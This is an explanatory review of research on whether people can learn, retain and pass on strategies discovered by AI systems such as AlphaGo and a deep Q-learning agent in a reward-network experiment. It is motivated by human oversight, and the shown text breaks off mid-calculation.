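# Can humans learn and retain strategies that AI systems discover? Learnability for human oversight

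## What does it mean to learn a strategy from an AI system?

AI systems sometimes solve a problem in a way that people rarely or never find. A well-known example comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program that DeepMind had trained on human games and then on games against itself, played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, a Korean professional with 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge. Players normally use a shoulder hit to press the opponent's stones towards the edge, but this one seemed to give the opponent territory (Go Magic, *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*). Professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From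 games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was where AlphaGo needed it to win the game.

AlphaGo won the match 4–1. After the final game, Google, DeepMind's owner, wrote that the chance of a human playing move 37 was 1 in 10,000. It gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, his only win, so a rare move does not necessarily come from a machine. Rare moves are not necessarily good, either. According to Go Magic, analysis with later, stronger programs shows that move 78 should not have worked and that AlphaGo lost because it answered badly. Later analysis has been more favorable to move 37. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later open-source program, would make one exchange of stones first and then play the same move.

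A strategy is a general way of choosing actions that works on new cases of a problem. A machine-discovered strategy is one that an AI system finds and that people rarely or never find unaided in the same setting. Whether people can learn such strategies, and keep using them after the machine is gone, matters for human oversight. In human oversight, people monitor an AI system with the knowledge and power to detect and correct its harmful or mistaken behaviour. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that stepping in requires both the understanding to recognise when action is needed and the control to act. An overseer who does not know a strategy may mistake it for an error, as the commentators did with move 37, or may let a real error through because they assume the machine is right.

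### Using an answer and learning a strategy

AlphaGo's Move 37 was played in a position that will almost certainly never come up again, so a player who memorises it gains next to nothing. Only the reasons the move was good are worth learning, and they are harder to copy. In *Innovations of AlphaGo*, Baker and Fan (2017) identified the program's greatest strength as its way of judging the whole board, rather than any one move or sequence.

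It can be hard to tell which of the two a player has learned. One of Baker and Fan's examples is the early 3-3 invasion, in which a player takes a corner near the start of the game. Players had long thought the textbook sequence unsuitable for the opening, because it gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo left out some of the usual exchanges, so it still won territory but gave away less influence. By April 2017 at least one professional had tried the new version in an official game. The game record doesn't show whether that player had learned a better way of weighing territory against influence or just a better corner sequence.

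Copied sequences can be useful. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's number one player, beat KataGo two games to one in a match that gave him a two-stone handicap. The Go teacher Nate Morse says in an interview with Lantz, in *go lives*, that Shin got through one of the most complicated corner sequences in Go without a mistake in the second game because he had memorised KataGo's answers. Morse adds that players had expected to copy the programs' new patterns, but the larger lesson was that a player can break off any pattern early when the rest of the board warrants it. That lesson is a strategy because it applies in positions that nobody has studied, whereas a memorised sequence helps only when an opponent starts it.

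Research on computers in education has long had terms for this difference. Salomon (1990), in *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, separated effects *with* a computer, which are improvements in a person's performance while using it, from effects *of* a computer, which are the lasting, general changes that using it leaves in the person. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, asked whether the ability at issue belongs to the person alone or to the person and machine together. For much work the joint ability is enough, as when an accountant uses a spreadsheet. Learning a strategy is an effect *of* the machine, so it shows only when the person works without the machine.

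Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describe a related idea using sets. If M is what machines know and H is what humans know, then M − H is what only machines know. Their prominent example is move 37. A person who learns the strategy moves something from M − H into the overlap, M ∩ H, whereas asking the machine for its move and playing it leaves M − H unchanged.

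### What "learned" can mean

Claims that people have learned from an AI system rest on evidence that varies widely in strength. "Learned" can mean any of the following, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Level | What the learner can do | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Reproduce one solution that the AI system has shown | Set the same problem again straight after the demonstration | Whether the learner could solve any other problem |
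| Unaided performance | Do well with no AI help available | Switch the system off and compare the score with one from before | Whether the learner is recalling particular cases |
| Transfer | Use the strategy on problems that did not come up during learning | Set new problems, some of them unlike the practice ones | Whether the learner knows what the strategy is |
| Stating the rule | Say what the strategy is and when it applies | Have judges who do not know the learner's score rate an explanation | Whether the learner can act on it |
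| Retention | Still use the strategy after a delay | Repeat the unaided test on fresh problems days, weeks or months later | Whether anyone else could pick it up |
| Teaching | Bring another person to use the strategy | Test the pupil, unaided | Whether the pupil could teach it in turn |

Most of these tests reveal little unless the learner was also tested before encountering the AI system, because skills the learner already had can be mistaken for new ones. Schut and colleagues, for instance, tested four chess grandmasters before and after showing them moves by AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that taught itself chess.

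Transfer is greater when the new situation differs more from the training. Solving a new problem that a computer generated by the same rules as the practice problems is a modest kind of transfer. Pan and Bjork (2020) describe a broader kind, in which people apply knowledge and skills across a range of relevant situations, not only ones that match the training. A Go player who can play AlphaGo's corner sequence correctly with different stones elsewhere on the board has shown modest transfer. Knowing when to leave some quite different local fight unfinished would show much more.

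The order of the middle levels is approximate. Stating the rule ranks above transfer because a person who can put a strategy into words can also check it, argue about it and work out where it should fail. But many skilled people cannot explain what they do, and plenty of people can recite a rule that they do not follow under pressure. Teaching does not always need words either. In the experiment reported in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026), each new group of participants learned only from recorded moves and never saw the written strategies that the researchers had also collected.

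The amount of practice matters as much as the level. Learnability is how readily people can come to use a strategy correctly without the AI system, given a stated amount of exposure and practice. A strategy that takes a professional two years of study and one that a novice picks up from four demonstrations are both learnable, so the label is not very informative unless the amount is also given.

### Performance during practice and learning that lasts

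A good score at the end of a training session is weak evidence of learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments on this point and defines learning as relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that support long-term retention and transfer. It defines performance as the temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge that can be observed and measured during practice or immediately after it.

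Learning can happen without any visible change in performance. In a 1930 experiment that the review describes, Tolman and Honzik put three groups of rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end and made the fewest errors. A second group never found food and made the most. The third group found no food before day 11, and up to then it made as many errors as the second group. Once the food appeared, its errors dropped at once to about the level of the regularly fed group. These rats had been learning the maze all along but had no reason to show it until there was food.

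The opposite case, in which performance looks good but learning lags behind, is more troublesome for AI assistance. Shea and Morgan (1979) had people learn three arm movements, each of which involved knocking over three of six small wooden barriers in a set order. Everyone practised each movement 18 times, either finishing one movement before starting the next or switching among them in an unpredictable order. The people who took one movement at a time were faster during practice, but the mixed-order group was faster on tests 10 minutes and 10 days later, and also did better on a movement that nobody had practised. Rohrer and Taylor (2007) found the same reversal with problems on the volumes of four kinds of solid. People who worked through one solid at a time solved more problems during practice, but fewer a week later, than people who had the problems in mixed order.

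A researcher who stopped measuring at the end of practice would have recommended the worse method in both cases. Soderstrom and Bjork also review evidence that learners often treat their own performance in practice as a reliable guide to what they will be able to do later. A participant's report of having learned a machine's strategy is therefore weak evidence that they have learned it.

None of these experiments involved AI, and results on arm movements and school geometry cannot be used to predict how fast a Go player forgets a new idea. The warning about measurement still applies, and it is more pressing with AI help, because a score that a person gets while using AI reflects the AI's work as well as the passing effects of practice. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, introduces notation that separates output from capability. Y is the immediate output, such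 as the essay or the code. K₀ and K₁ are the person's unassisted capability before and after a period of AI use, which researchers measure without the tool and with retention and transfer included. The change in capability, ΔK = K₁ − K₀, cannot be inferred from a rise in Y.

The numbers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a group of people takes a test of planning problems four times, with new problems of equal difficulty each time and a maximum score of 100 points.

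| Measurement (invented figures) | Score | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, before any AI help | 50 | – |
| With the AI system | 90 | 40 (assisted gain) |
| Unaided, straight after | 70 | 20 (immediate learning gain) |
| Unaided, a week later | 60 | 10 (retained gain) |

This group's scores rose by 40 points with the AI system, but the gain fell to 20 points when the system was removed and to 10 within a week. Two reports could therefore truthfully give the gain as 40 points or as 10. By Soderstrom and Bjork's definitions, only the last score is good evidence of learning, because a test straight after practice still measures performance.

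Even the 10 points have to be compared with the results of a second group that practised for the same time without the AI system. If that group also scored 60 a week later, the system added nothing lasting. A higher score also doesn't show which strategy people used, because they may simply have got better at their old one. To show that people learned the system's strategy, researchers have to examine people's choices as well as their scores.

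### Retention in a person, preservation in a population

The test a week later measures retention, which is what one person can still do unaided after a delay. Retention depends on that person's memory and practice. Preservation is the survival of a strategy in a population as new learners replace old ones. It depends on how many people know the strategy, how often those who watch them learn it, and whether newcomers choose the right people to watch.

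Retention and transmission can each occur without the other. If a master remembers a technique for fifty years but never teaches it, the technique is lost when the master dies. A population could keep a strategy going for generations even if every member forgot it within a month, as long as each of them passed it on in the first week. Written records are not enough to preserve a strategy. Anyone can replay move 37 from the record of the game, but the strategy survives only while somebody can use it in a new position.

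The experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues measured whether a strategy was preserved across successive "generations" of participants, but it barely tested retention. The median participant finished the whole study in under 14 minutes, so hardly anyone had to remember the strategy for longer than that. A strategy could pass through every generation of such an experiment even if most people would forget it overnight.

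## Can people learn a machine-discovered strategy and pass it on?

People can learn a machine-discovered strategy and pass it on, at least when the strategy is simple and they can see its benefit. The most direct evidence is a 2026 experiment in which Brinkmann and colleagues gave 1,155 people a game whose best strategy is counterintuitive, let a small AI system find that strategy, and then checked whether people preserved it after the system was gone. They adapted the game from earlier planning tasks, including one that Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) used in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* to study whether people pass on what they learn from algorithms.

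### The reward network

The game takes place on a "reward network" of 12 nodes joined by 30 one-way links. Each link is worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points. A player starts at a given node and tries to collect as many points as possible in ten moves. The screen shows only the links leading out of nodes the player has already visited.

Each node also has a level from 0 to 3, which players cannot see. Some links between level-0 nodes are worth 200 points. Links worth 400 points start only from level 3, and every route from level 0 to level 3 includes at least three links that cost points. A player who always takes the biggest reward on offer therefore tends to stay at the bottom. Brinkmann and colleagues call this the myopic strategy, and at best it earns

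10 × 200 = 2,000 points.

The best strategy is to take three losses straight away and then spend the other seven moves on the largest rewards:

3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650 points.

After three moves, the myopic player has 600 points and the player who took the losses has −150. The gap then closes by 200 points a move, so the player who took the losses pulls ahead only on the seventh move, with 1,450 points to 1,400. Someone who takes one loss and then checks the available links will see no 400-point link, and could reasonably conclude that the loss was a mistake.

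These totals are maximums, and the exact scores varied between networks. The researchers generated the networks by computer and threw out the roughly 9% in which the myopic strategy beat a simple rule of taking a −50 link whenever there is one. The strategy people had to learn can therefore be stated in one sentence: take the losses first, then collect the big rewards.

### How the machine found the strategy, and why people did not

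The AI system was a small neural network that the researchers trained with deep Q-learning. In this method, the network estimates a "Q-value" for every available move, meaning the total reward to expect from making that move and playing well afterwards. Training pushes each estimate towards a target:

y = r + γ max Q(o′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, max Q(o′, a′) is the highest Q-value among the moves available next, and γ, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. A losing move can therefore have a high value. Suppose the network has learned that standing on level 3 with seven moves left is worth 7 × 400 = 2,800 points. Ignoring the discount, the losing link that leads there is worth −50 + 2,800 = 2,750. The loss before it is worth 2,700, and the first loss 2,650.

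The system could not learn any of this until it reached level 3, which it did by trying a huge number of moves. It began by moving at random and relied more on its estimates as training went on. In about five minutes it played 20,000 rounds on 1,000 practice networks, while a person given the same time got through six networks. Like the human players, it received information only about the next available links, and it did no explicit planning. It also learned the myopic strategy first and the better one only with further training.

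People also tended to avoid losses while exploring. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the odds of a route containing three losses were only about 0.3 times as high in people's play as in random play. One participant, quoted in an earlier version of the paper, wrote that "Picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all."

Psychologists had seen this reluctance before. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, had people plan sequences of two to eight moves among six states, after learning how the states were connected. Participants tended to stop considering a sequence as soon as it reached a large loss. They did this both in a version of the task where avoiding the loss cost them nothing and in two versions where it cost them money. Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy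 individuals*, found the same habit in 31 healthy people and 30 people with depression, with no difference between the groups.

The parallel is inexact because participants in those two experiments knew the map and could have planned beyond the loss, whereas players of the reward network had to take the loss to find out what came after it. Their aversion to losses therefore kept them from gathering the information they needed. Brinkmann and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that more opportunity to practise weakened the aversion, although even those who practised most did so for only a few minutes.

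### Passing it on

The researchers divided the players into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight. Half of the populations were entirely human. In the other half, three of the eight players in the first generation were trained machines, and all later players were human.

People in the first generation practised on six networks and then recorded their solutions to four more. Each later participant practised on two networks, saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and picked one as a demonstrator. For each of four networks, the participant watched a replay of the demonstrator's moves, repeated them, tried the network alone and saw how their own solution compared with the demonstrator's. The participant then recorded solutions to four new networks for the next generation. Participants knew that some demonstrators might be machines but not which ones,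 and replays ran at the same pace for human and machine demonstrators.

In the human-only populations, one of the 600 people discovered the strategy. That person was in the fourth generation, and four people in the fifth generation learned it. Across all 30 populations, none of the 195 people in the first generation discovered it.

The strategy spread from the machines to people in all 15 mixed populations. In 9 of them, it was still present in the last generation. In the other 6, at least one person in the second generation learned it, but it later died out.

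The test for whether the strategy was "still there" was lenient. The researchers counted a generation as having the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, which a myopic player cannot reach, so one person in eight was enough. The sample of populations is also small, so a standard 95% confidence interval for 9 out of 15 is wide, from about 32% to 84%.

The average scores better indicate how widely people used the strategy. The table combines the published results with fitted averages from the paper's earlier version, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025).

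| Measure | Second generation | Fifth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, mixed populations | 1,887 | 1,815 |
| Average score, human-only populations | 1,482 | 1,586 |
| Difference | 405 | 229 |
| Odds of making the machines' move, mixed relative to human-only | 3.1 times | 1.9 times |

People in the mixed populations clearly did better than those in the human-only populations, even in the last generation, four steps away from the machines. But their average was below 2,000, so many were either not using the strategy or making mistakes with it. Their advantage also shrank by more than 40% in three generations. More than half of that drop came from improvement in the human-only populations, where nearly everybody was still playing without the strategy. The rest came from falling scores in the mixed populations.

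If populations kept losing the strategy at the same rate, about half of those that still had it would lose it every four generations, though this is a rough projection from six losses. Brinkmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger groups were better at retaining complex discoveries, so a strategy might last longer in groups of more than eight.

### Choosing whom to copy

Participants were good at choosing demonstrators. Overall, 86.7% chose the highest scorer on offer, and in the second generation of the mixed populations, 90% chose a machine. By the last generation, every participant in those populations had a chain of demonstrators leading back to a machine. These chains record only who watched whom, so they don't show that the strategy was passed on, and six of the populations had lost it.

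An earlier experiment without machines shows how much these choices can matter. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022), 3,450 people tried to put six images into a hidden order using as few comparisons as possible. The more efficient of the two common methods, gnome sort, involves comparing neighbouring images, moving one back until it fits, and then returning to where that sweep began. Only 13% of first-generation participants used it. It was also hard to pass on. About 65% of people who learned from a high-performing demonstrator did not become high performers themselves.

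Gnome sort still came to dominate 8 of the 10 populations where learners could see demonstrators' scores. Selection sort dominated 9 of the 10 populations where they could not. It is less efficient, but its fixed list of 15 comparisons is easier to remember. A population can keep a strategy that most individual learners fail to pick up when people know whom to copy.

In the reward network study, the machines mattered because they found a strategy that people almost never found. Once the strategy was in the population, its survival doesn't seem to have depended on its having come from a machine. A person who happened to know it might have passed it on in the same way, as the lone human discoverer briefly did.

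### What the participants had learned

The participants did more than copy answers. They recorded their final solutions on networks they had not seen before, where a memorised sequence of moves would have been useless. This is evidence of transfer, but only modest transfer, because all the networks had the same set of rewards and the same hidden levels. It is an open question whether people who learned to accept a loss in this game would do so in a different one.

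Brinkmann and colleagues examined individual moves as well as scores to check whether people had changed their strategy. At each step, they fed a participant's moves so far into the three trained machines and checked whether the participant's next move matched the one most of the machines chose. People in the mixed populations played more like the machines than people in the human-only populations did. Their odds of a match were about three times as high in the second generation and nearly twice as high in the fifth.

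Many people in the mixed populations could also describe the strategy. In each generation after the first, about 30% to 50% of them wrote down a strategy that involved deliberately accepting losses. Three annotators who did not know which population each person came from judged the answers and agreed closely. The timing suggests that people got the idea from the demonstrations. Brinkmann and colleagues found that 2.7% of learners in the mixed populations described the strategy before watching a demonstrator and 39.8% did afterwards. In the human-only populations, the share went from 1.7% to 1.9%.

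Participants knew that the next generation would not see these descriptions and had little reason to write carefully, so more than 39.8% may have understood the rule. Some learners may also have taken the losses without being able to say why.

The evidence is weakest on retention, because the researchers gave the final test right after the lesson and did not retest anyone later.

Participants also had much better teaching materials than apprentices get in most fields. The replays were exact, and the website made learners repeat every move, giving them 100 points for a correct repetition and taking away 100 for a wrong one. People who had mastered the strategy only had to play well while the software recorded them, without having to explain the strategy or notice what a pupil was getting wrong.

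### The versions that failed

Brinkmann and colleagues ran ten rounds of pilot studies before settling on this design. They describe most of these rounds in the supplement to the earlier version, and the failed pilots are as informative as the final result.

| Pilot | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small network, fully visible | Nobody found the strategy, and people who saw it could not repeat it |
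| 2 | More time, and the strategy in writing | 4 of 10 could reproduce or describe it |
| 3 | Repeated watching and trying | 2 of 10 partly learned it |
| 5 | Simpler task, with a clearer difference in points | Most learned it, but some people also found it unaided |
| 6 | Links hidden until the player reached them | 3 of 10 understood it but struggled to carry it out |
| 7 | Clearer contrast between the learner's and demonstrator's solutions | 5 of 10 partly learned it |
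| 8 | Losses only on the way up, and no links back to the bottom | 6 of 10 used it, 3 of them without error; nobody found it unaided |
| 9 | More participants | 7 of 20 learned it; none of 51 found it unaided |
| 10 | No networks in which the myopic strategy did better | 9 of 20 copied it without error |

In some of the pilots, the best strategy required taking exactly three large losses. Participants struggled to learn this in the time they had, so the researchers simplified it to taking a loss whenever one was available. They report more generally in the published paper that people could not learn and pass on strategies that needed long, precise sequences of actions. Even these strategies were for a ten-move game and were far simpler than anything in professional Go.

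The pilots had only 10 or 20 learners each, and the researchers often changed several things at once, so the table can't show which change helped most. It does show that they adjusted the task until people could learn the strategy but not discover it on their own. That is a sensible way to test whether such transmission is possible at all, but it doesn't show how many AI-discovered strategies would meet both conditions.

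The design also made the strategy harder to discover. In early pilots, where the whole network was visible, a few people found the strategy by working backwards from the largest rewards. The final version prevented this by hiding the links. Brinkmann and colleagues defend this choice because people often cannot see the later consequences of their actions in real problems either. They also acknowledge that the game was small enough for a computer to explore by brute force, unlike many real problems.

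Even in the last pilot, fewer than half of the learners copied the strategy without error. But each generation had eight learners, and if each had an independent 45% chance of learning the strategy, the chance of all eight failing would be less than 1%. Six populations still lost it, so the chance of learning it must have been lower in at least some of them. A likely reason is that the demonstrators in the pilot were programs following a fixed rule, whereas from the third generation onwards people in the experiment learned from other people, who made mistakes.

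### Three conditions for a lasting strategy

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine can permanently change how people solve a problem only if its strategy meets three conditions. People must be unlikely to find the strategy themselves, or the machine adds nothing. They must be able to learn it and pass it on. Its advantage must also be easy to recognise, or people will have no reason to copy it.

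The main experiment met all three conditions at once and did not vary them, so it cannot show that each is necessary. The paper's computer simulation supports that claim, as do the pilots, less formally. People found the strategy without help in pilot 5, few could learn it in pilots 2 and 3, and some in pilot 9 were confused by networks where the strategy was no better than the myopic one. Thompson and colleagues provide better evidence for the third condition because they compared populations with and without visible scores.

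The first two conditions often conflict, because a strategy that is long and intricate enough to be hard to find will usually be hard to learn too. The reward network's strategy is instead hard to find because people dislike the first step, and once they have seen somebody take that step and come out ahead, they have little left to learn. If this carries over to other settings, people should learn most easily from machines where habit or bias has kept them from a simple idea, and least easily where the machine's advantage is handling more detail than a person can.

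The third condition was also unusually easy to meet, because learners could see every demonstrator's score. Learners have no such score when results take years to appear or experts disagree about which results are good.

In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release about the experiment, *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), co-lead author Thomas Eisenmann contrasts the findings with the common worry that AI will make people more dependent. He argues that machine discoveries can help people develop and preserve new skills if the discoveries are comprehensible. The experiment supports this for one such discovery.

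Brinkmann and colleagues cite AlphaFold as an example of a discovery that has not become a human skill. AlphaFold, built by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. Its predictions are far better than people could make unaided, but the researchers note that they have not yet led to new human intuitions about how proteins fold. They class AlphaFold as an unlearnable discovery that people can preserve only by keeping the machine.

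*Computational Protein Science in the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) similarly reports that scientists have gained hardly any explicit physical insight from AlphaFold 2 and use it as a black box that supplies probably accurate observations. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), this is because the system does not derive structures from a compact theory of folding, so it contains no rule that somebody could teach. The AI system in the reward network also contained only numerical weights and no written rule, but its moves followed such a simple pattern that people could work out the rule by watching four games. AlphaFold 2 produces a finished structure, with no series of moves for a learner to follow.

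People have not learned AlphaFold2's method so far, but the evidence does not show that it is unlearnable. *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (2026) raises the possibility that the system's 93 million parameters hold something closer to a general understanding of folding than to a table of known structures. The researchers are systematically disturbing those parameters to find out what they encode. Even if they succeed, the resulting description of folding might be far too long for anyone to use without a computer.

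## How do visible solutions, practice and salience affect learning?

People do not always retain a better solution that a machine has shown them. Four years before the reward network study, Brinkmann and colleagues ran an experiment in which an algorithm's solutions helped the next person who saw them, but the benefit was gone a few people later. Both experiments developed from the same planning task, so their differences offer some clues about what makes a strategy last.

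### The experiment in which the gain vanished

In the 2022 experiment, 177 participants played on networks of six nodes. Each node had two outgoing links, each worth −100, −20, 20 or 140 points, and the player had to choose a path of eight moves. The whole network was visible from the start. Before playing, each participant saw the previous player's score and a 15-second animation of that player's path through the same network. The participant then had 15 seconds to enter a path, and lost 500 points for failing to finish.

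The researchers ran two chains of eight players on each of 800 networks. In one chain every player was human, and in the other the second player was an algorithm. A habit of avoiding large losses lowered a player's expected score on half of the networks and raised it on the other half.

The algorithm's design came from the model that Huys and colleagues had used to describe people's reluctance to look past a loss. In that model, the value of a move is

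value = immediate reward + (1 − γ) × value of the best next move

where γ is the rate at which the player stops thinking ahead. The researchers estimated that people's γ was 0.20 after most moves but 0.45 after a loss of 100 points. They gave the algorithm the opposite bias, with a γ of 0.50 after most moves and only 0.05 after a large loss.

In an invented example, one move loses 100 points but leads to 300, for a total of 200, while another gains 20 and leads to 100, for a total of 120. A person with the estimated habits would value the moves at 65 and 100 and choose the second, whereas the algorithm would value them at 185 and 70 and choose the first. The researchers also adjusted how randomly the algorithm played, so that it would play differently from people but get about the same average score.

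On the networks where avoiding losses hurt performance, people who came directly after the algorithm scored 30.8 points more than the model predicted they would without it (95% confidence interval 15.2 to 46.4). Human-only chains improved by about 3.9 points from one player to the next, so this gain equalled about eight steps of human-only improvement. The next person in the chain scored only 13.2 points above the prediction, and the confidence interval included zero. There was no detectable gain from the fifth player onwards.

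Loss avoidance affected what people copied. People copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm's solutions than from human solutions with equal scores. Participants did not know which solutions came from the algorithm, so they cannot have been reacting to its being a machine. In the human-only chains, people also copied slightly less from solutions with more large losses. High scores encouraged copying, but not enough for the unpopular moves to keep being passed on.

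Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, had already found a similar pull towards intuitive solutions in an experiment without machines. Their participants adjusted the length and width of a virtual arrowhead to make it score well in a hunting game. Each person briefly saw the previous person's design, rebuilt it from memory and then tried out improvements. If μ is the design that people find most natural and θ* is the best one, the researchers' model predicts that a chain will settle at

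μ + β(θ* − μ)

with β somewhere between 0 and 1. In the experiment β was about one third, so the chains stopped only a third of the way from the intuitive design to the best one. Average scores were 950 when the best design was close to people's intuitions and 856 when it was furthest away.

The model gives intuition a weight of σ²/(σ² + δ²), where σ² is the noise in how people perceive the inherited design and δ² is how widely their intuitive designs vary. People should therefore rely more on intuition when they see a solution less clearly. If the model carries over from arrowheads to sequences of moves, a single quick replay is a poor way to teach a counterintuitive path.

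Brinkmann and colleagues point out that a chain like theirs must eventually lose the effect of a single early intervention, because each step carries some chance of losing the solution. Human bias sped up this loss. In their computer model, performance stayed higher when algorithms kept reappearing along the chain. That is closer to the situation of Go players who train with a program every day.

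### Comparing the two designs

The later experiment was different in almost every respect that might affect learning.

| Feature | 2022 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | One 15-second replay | Four replays, with the learner repeating every move |
| Practice | One attempt, within 15 seconds | An attempt after each replay, then a comparison with the demonstrator's solution |
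| Choice of demonstrator | None | One of five, with their average scores on display |
| Machine's skill | About the same as a person's | Much better than nearly everyone's |
| Machine players | One, in second place | Three of the eight in the first generation |
| Largest loss and gain | −100 and 140 | −50 and 400 |
| View of the network | Complete | Only links from nodes already visited |
| Solutions passed on | Paths through the same network | Paths through new networks |

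Because all these features changed at once, we cannot tell from the comparison which one made the strategy last. The measure of success also changed. In 2022 each step of a chain had one person, so a single poor learner could end the transmission, whereas in 2026 one successful learner out of eight was enough to continue it.

The last row of the table may matter as much as any other. In the 2022 study, a participant could copy a path without working out any general rule, and Brinkmann and colleagues say they were studying the transmission of behaviour rather than strategy. Participants also had little chance to learn the rule, because only 800 of the 12,000 human rounds (one in 15) came directly after the algorithm, and nothing marked those rounds as different. In the 2026 study, a learner who chose a machine saw it take early losses four times in a row.

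Other research has examined visible solutions, practice and salience separately, though mostly with ordinary school or office skills.

### Visible solutions

A worked example is a problem shown with every step of its solution. Sweller and Cooper (1985), in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*, found that students who studied worked examples spent less time learning than students who solved the same problems themselves. The worked-example group then solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. The usual explanation is that beginners searching for an answer have little attention left to notice how the solution works.

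The benefit appeared only on problems with the same structure as the examples. How much examples help also depends on what the learner already knows. In *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (2003), Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues reviewed evidence that guidance that helps beginners can stop helping more experienced learners, and can even hold them back. A professional Go player may therefore need a different kind of demonstration from a novice who has just learned the rules of the reward network.

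One randomised experiment in *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people learn from examples written by AI. The 2,003 participants had a short lesson on five principles of clear professional writing. Some then practised by rewriting a cover letter on their own, some practised with an AI tool, and some only looked at a version that the AI had rewritten. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI.

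The people who had only looked at the example scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than those who had practised alone, despite spending about three minutes less on the task. They did as well as the people who had practised with the AI tool. Among the 633 people who took another test a day later, the advantage over practising alone was 0.32 standard deviations. An AI model graded the letters, but human judges who compared pairs of letters also preferred those by people who had seen the example.

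This is good evidence that people can learn from a visible AI solution without producing anything themselves. It is weaker evidence about machine-discovered strategies, because the participants already had the five principles in words and the example only had to show how to apply them. Lira and colleagues also note that a finished letter shows the principles used to write it, whereas the final answer to a mathematics problem often reveals little about how someone reached it.

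The reward network falls between these cases. A replay shows every move and the points it earns. It doesn't show how the machine discovered the strategy, but the learner doesn't need to know that. A Go program's move is harder to learn from because much of the reason for it lies in variations that neither player plays.

A visible solution can also be more useful than a description. In a follow-up to their sorting experiment, Thompson and colleagues found that people passed on complex methods mainly through demonstrations, although written descriptions helped too. Similarly, in Brinkmann and colleagues' pilots for the reward network, most people failed to learn an early version of the strategy from written instructions, and making the text more prominent brought no significant improvement.

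### Practice

Practice without a good example to follow may achieve very little. Another of Lira and colleagues' cover-letter experiments, with 2,238 people, included a group that did no practice. A day later, the people who had practised alone did no better than this group, while those who had practised with the AI tool had an advantage of about 0.4 standard deviations over both. The practice lasted only about four minutes, so the result is not evidence about months of serious training.

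Thompson and colleagues had some participants work alone through 52 sorting problems, as many as four generations would have faced in total. These people did better than participants who learned from random demonstrators without seeing any scores. They still did worse than participants who could choose successful demonstrators, so long practice did not replace access to a rare good method.

Once people have seen a method, practice helps them remember it. Recalling something from memory is often better for this than looking at it again. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), students read a passage and then either reread it or wrote down what they could remember. The rereaders recalled more than the other group after five minutes (81% versus 75%) but less after a week (42% versus 56%).

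Spreading practice out also helps. Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, taught more than 1,350 people a set of facts, had them review the facts after various gaps and tested them up to a year later. The best gap was longer when people had to remember the facts for longer. For a test a week after the review, it was about 20% to 40% of the week, or one to three days. For a test a year later, it was 5% to 10% of the year, or roughly three to five weeks.

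In the 2026 experiment, learners solved each network alone after repeating the demonstrator's moves. This made them retrieve the solution, but only moments after they had seen it, and the session was too short for useful spacing. To help people remember a machine's strategy for months, a teacher could show a few complete solutions, then set new problems without the solutions, and return to them after several days. This is a reasonable guess based on studies of texts and facts, which are simpler than a strategy for choosing moves.

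The early pilots suggest that the strategy itself limits how much practice can help. Most people did not learn the strategy even after repeated rounds of watching and trying, but most did when the task was simpler. However, Brinkmann and colleagues ran these versions one after another, without random assignment.

Learning probably depends on what people do during practice as well as how long they practice. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who put in more independent effort while AI help was available gained more skill. This is a correlation, so it may partly reflect differences between people who chose to make that effort and those who didn't.

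### Noticing which strategy works

In the sorting experiment, the more efficient but harder method usually took over only where learners could see demonstrators' scores. Thompson and colleagues ran ten pairs of populations, with scores visible in only one population of each pair. Both populations in a pair started from the same first generation, so the visibility of scores explains the difference. In the last four generations, average performance was 0.51 out of 1 in the populations with visible scores and 0.43 in the others.

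A simple calculation shows why the choice of demonstrator has such a large effect. Suppose that 45% of people who watch a strategy learn it, as in the last reward network pilot, and that nobody rediscovers it. If learners choose demonstrators at random, the share who know the strategy falls by more than half in each generation. Starting from three people in eight, it drops below 2% after four generations.

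Now suppose that each learner sees the scores of five people and always picks the best. The learner misses the strategy only if none of the five uses it, or if the lesson fails. If p is the share of people who know the strategy now, the share in the next generation is

0.45 × [1 − (1 − p)⁵]

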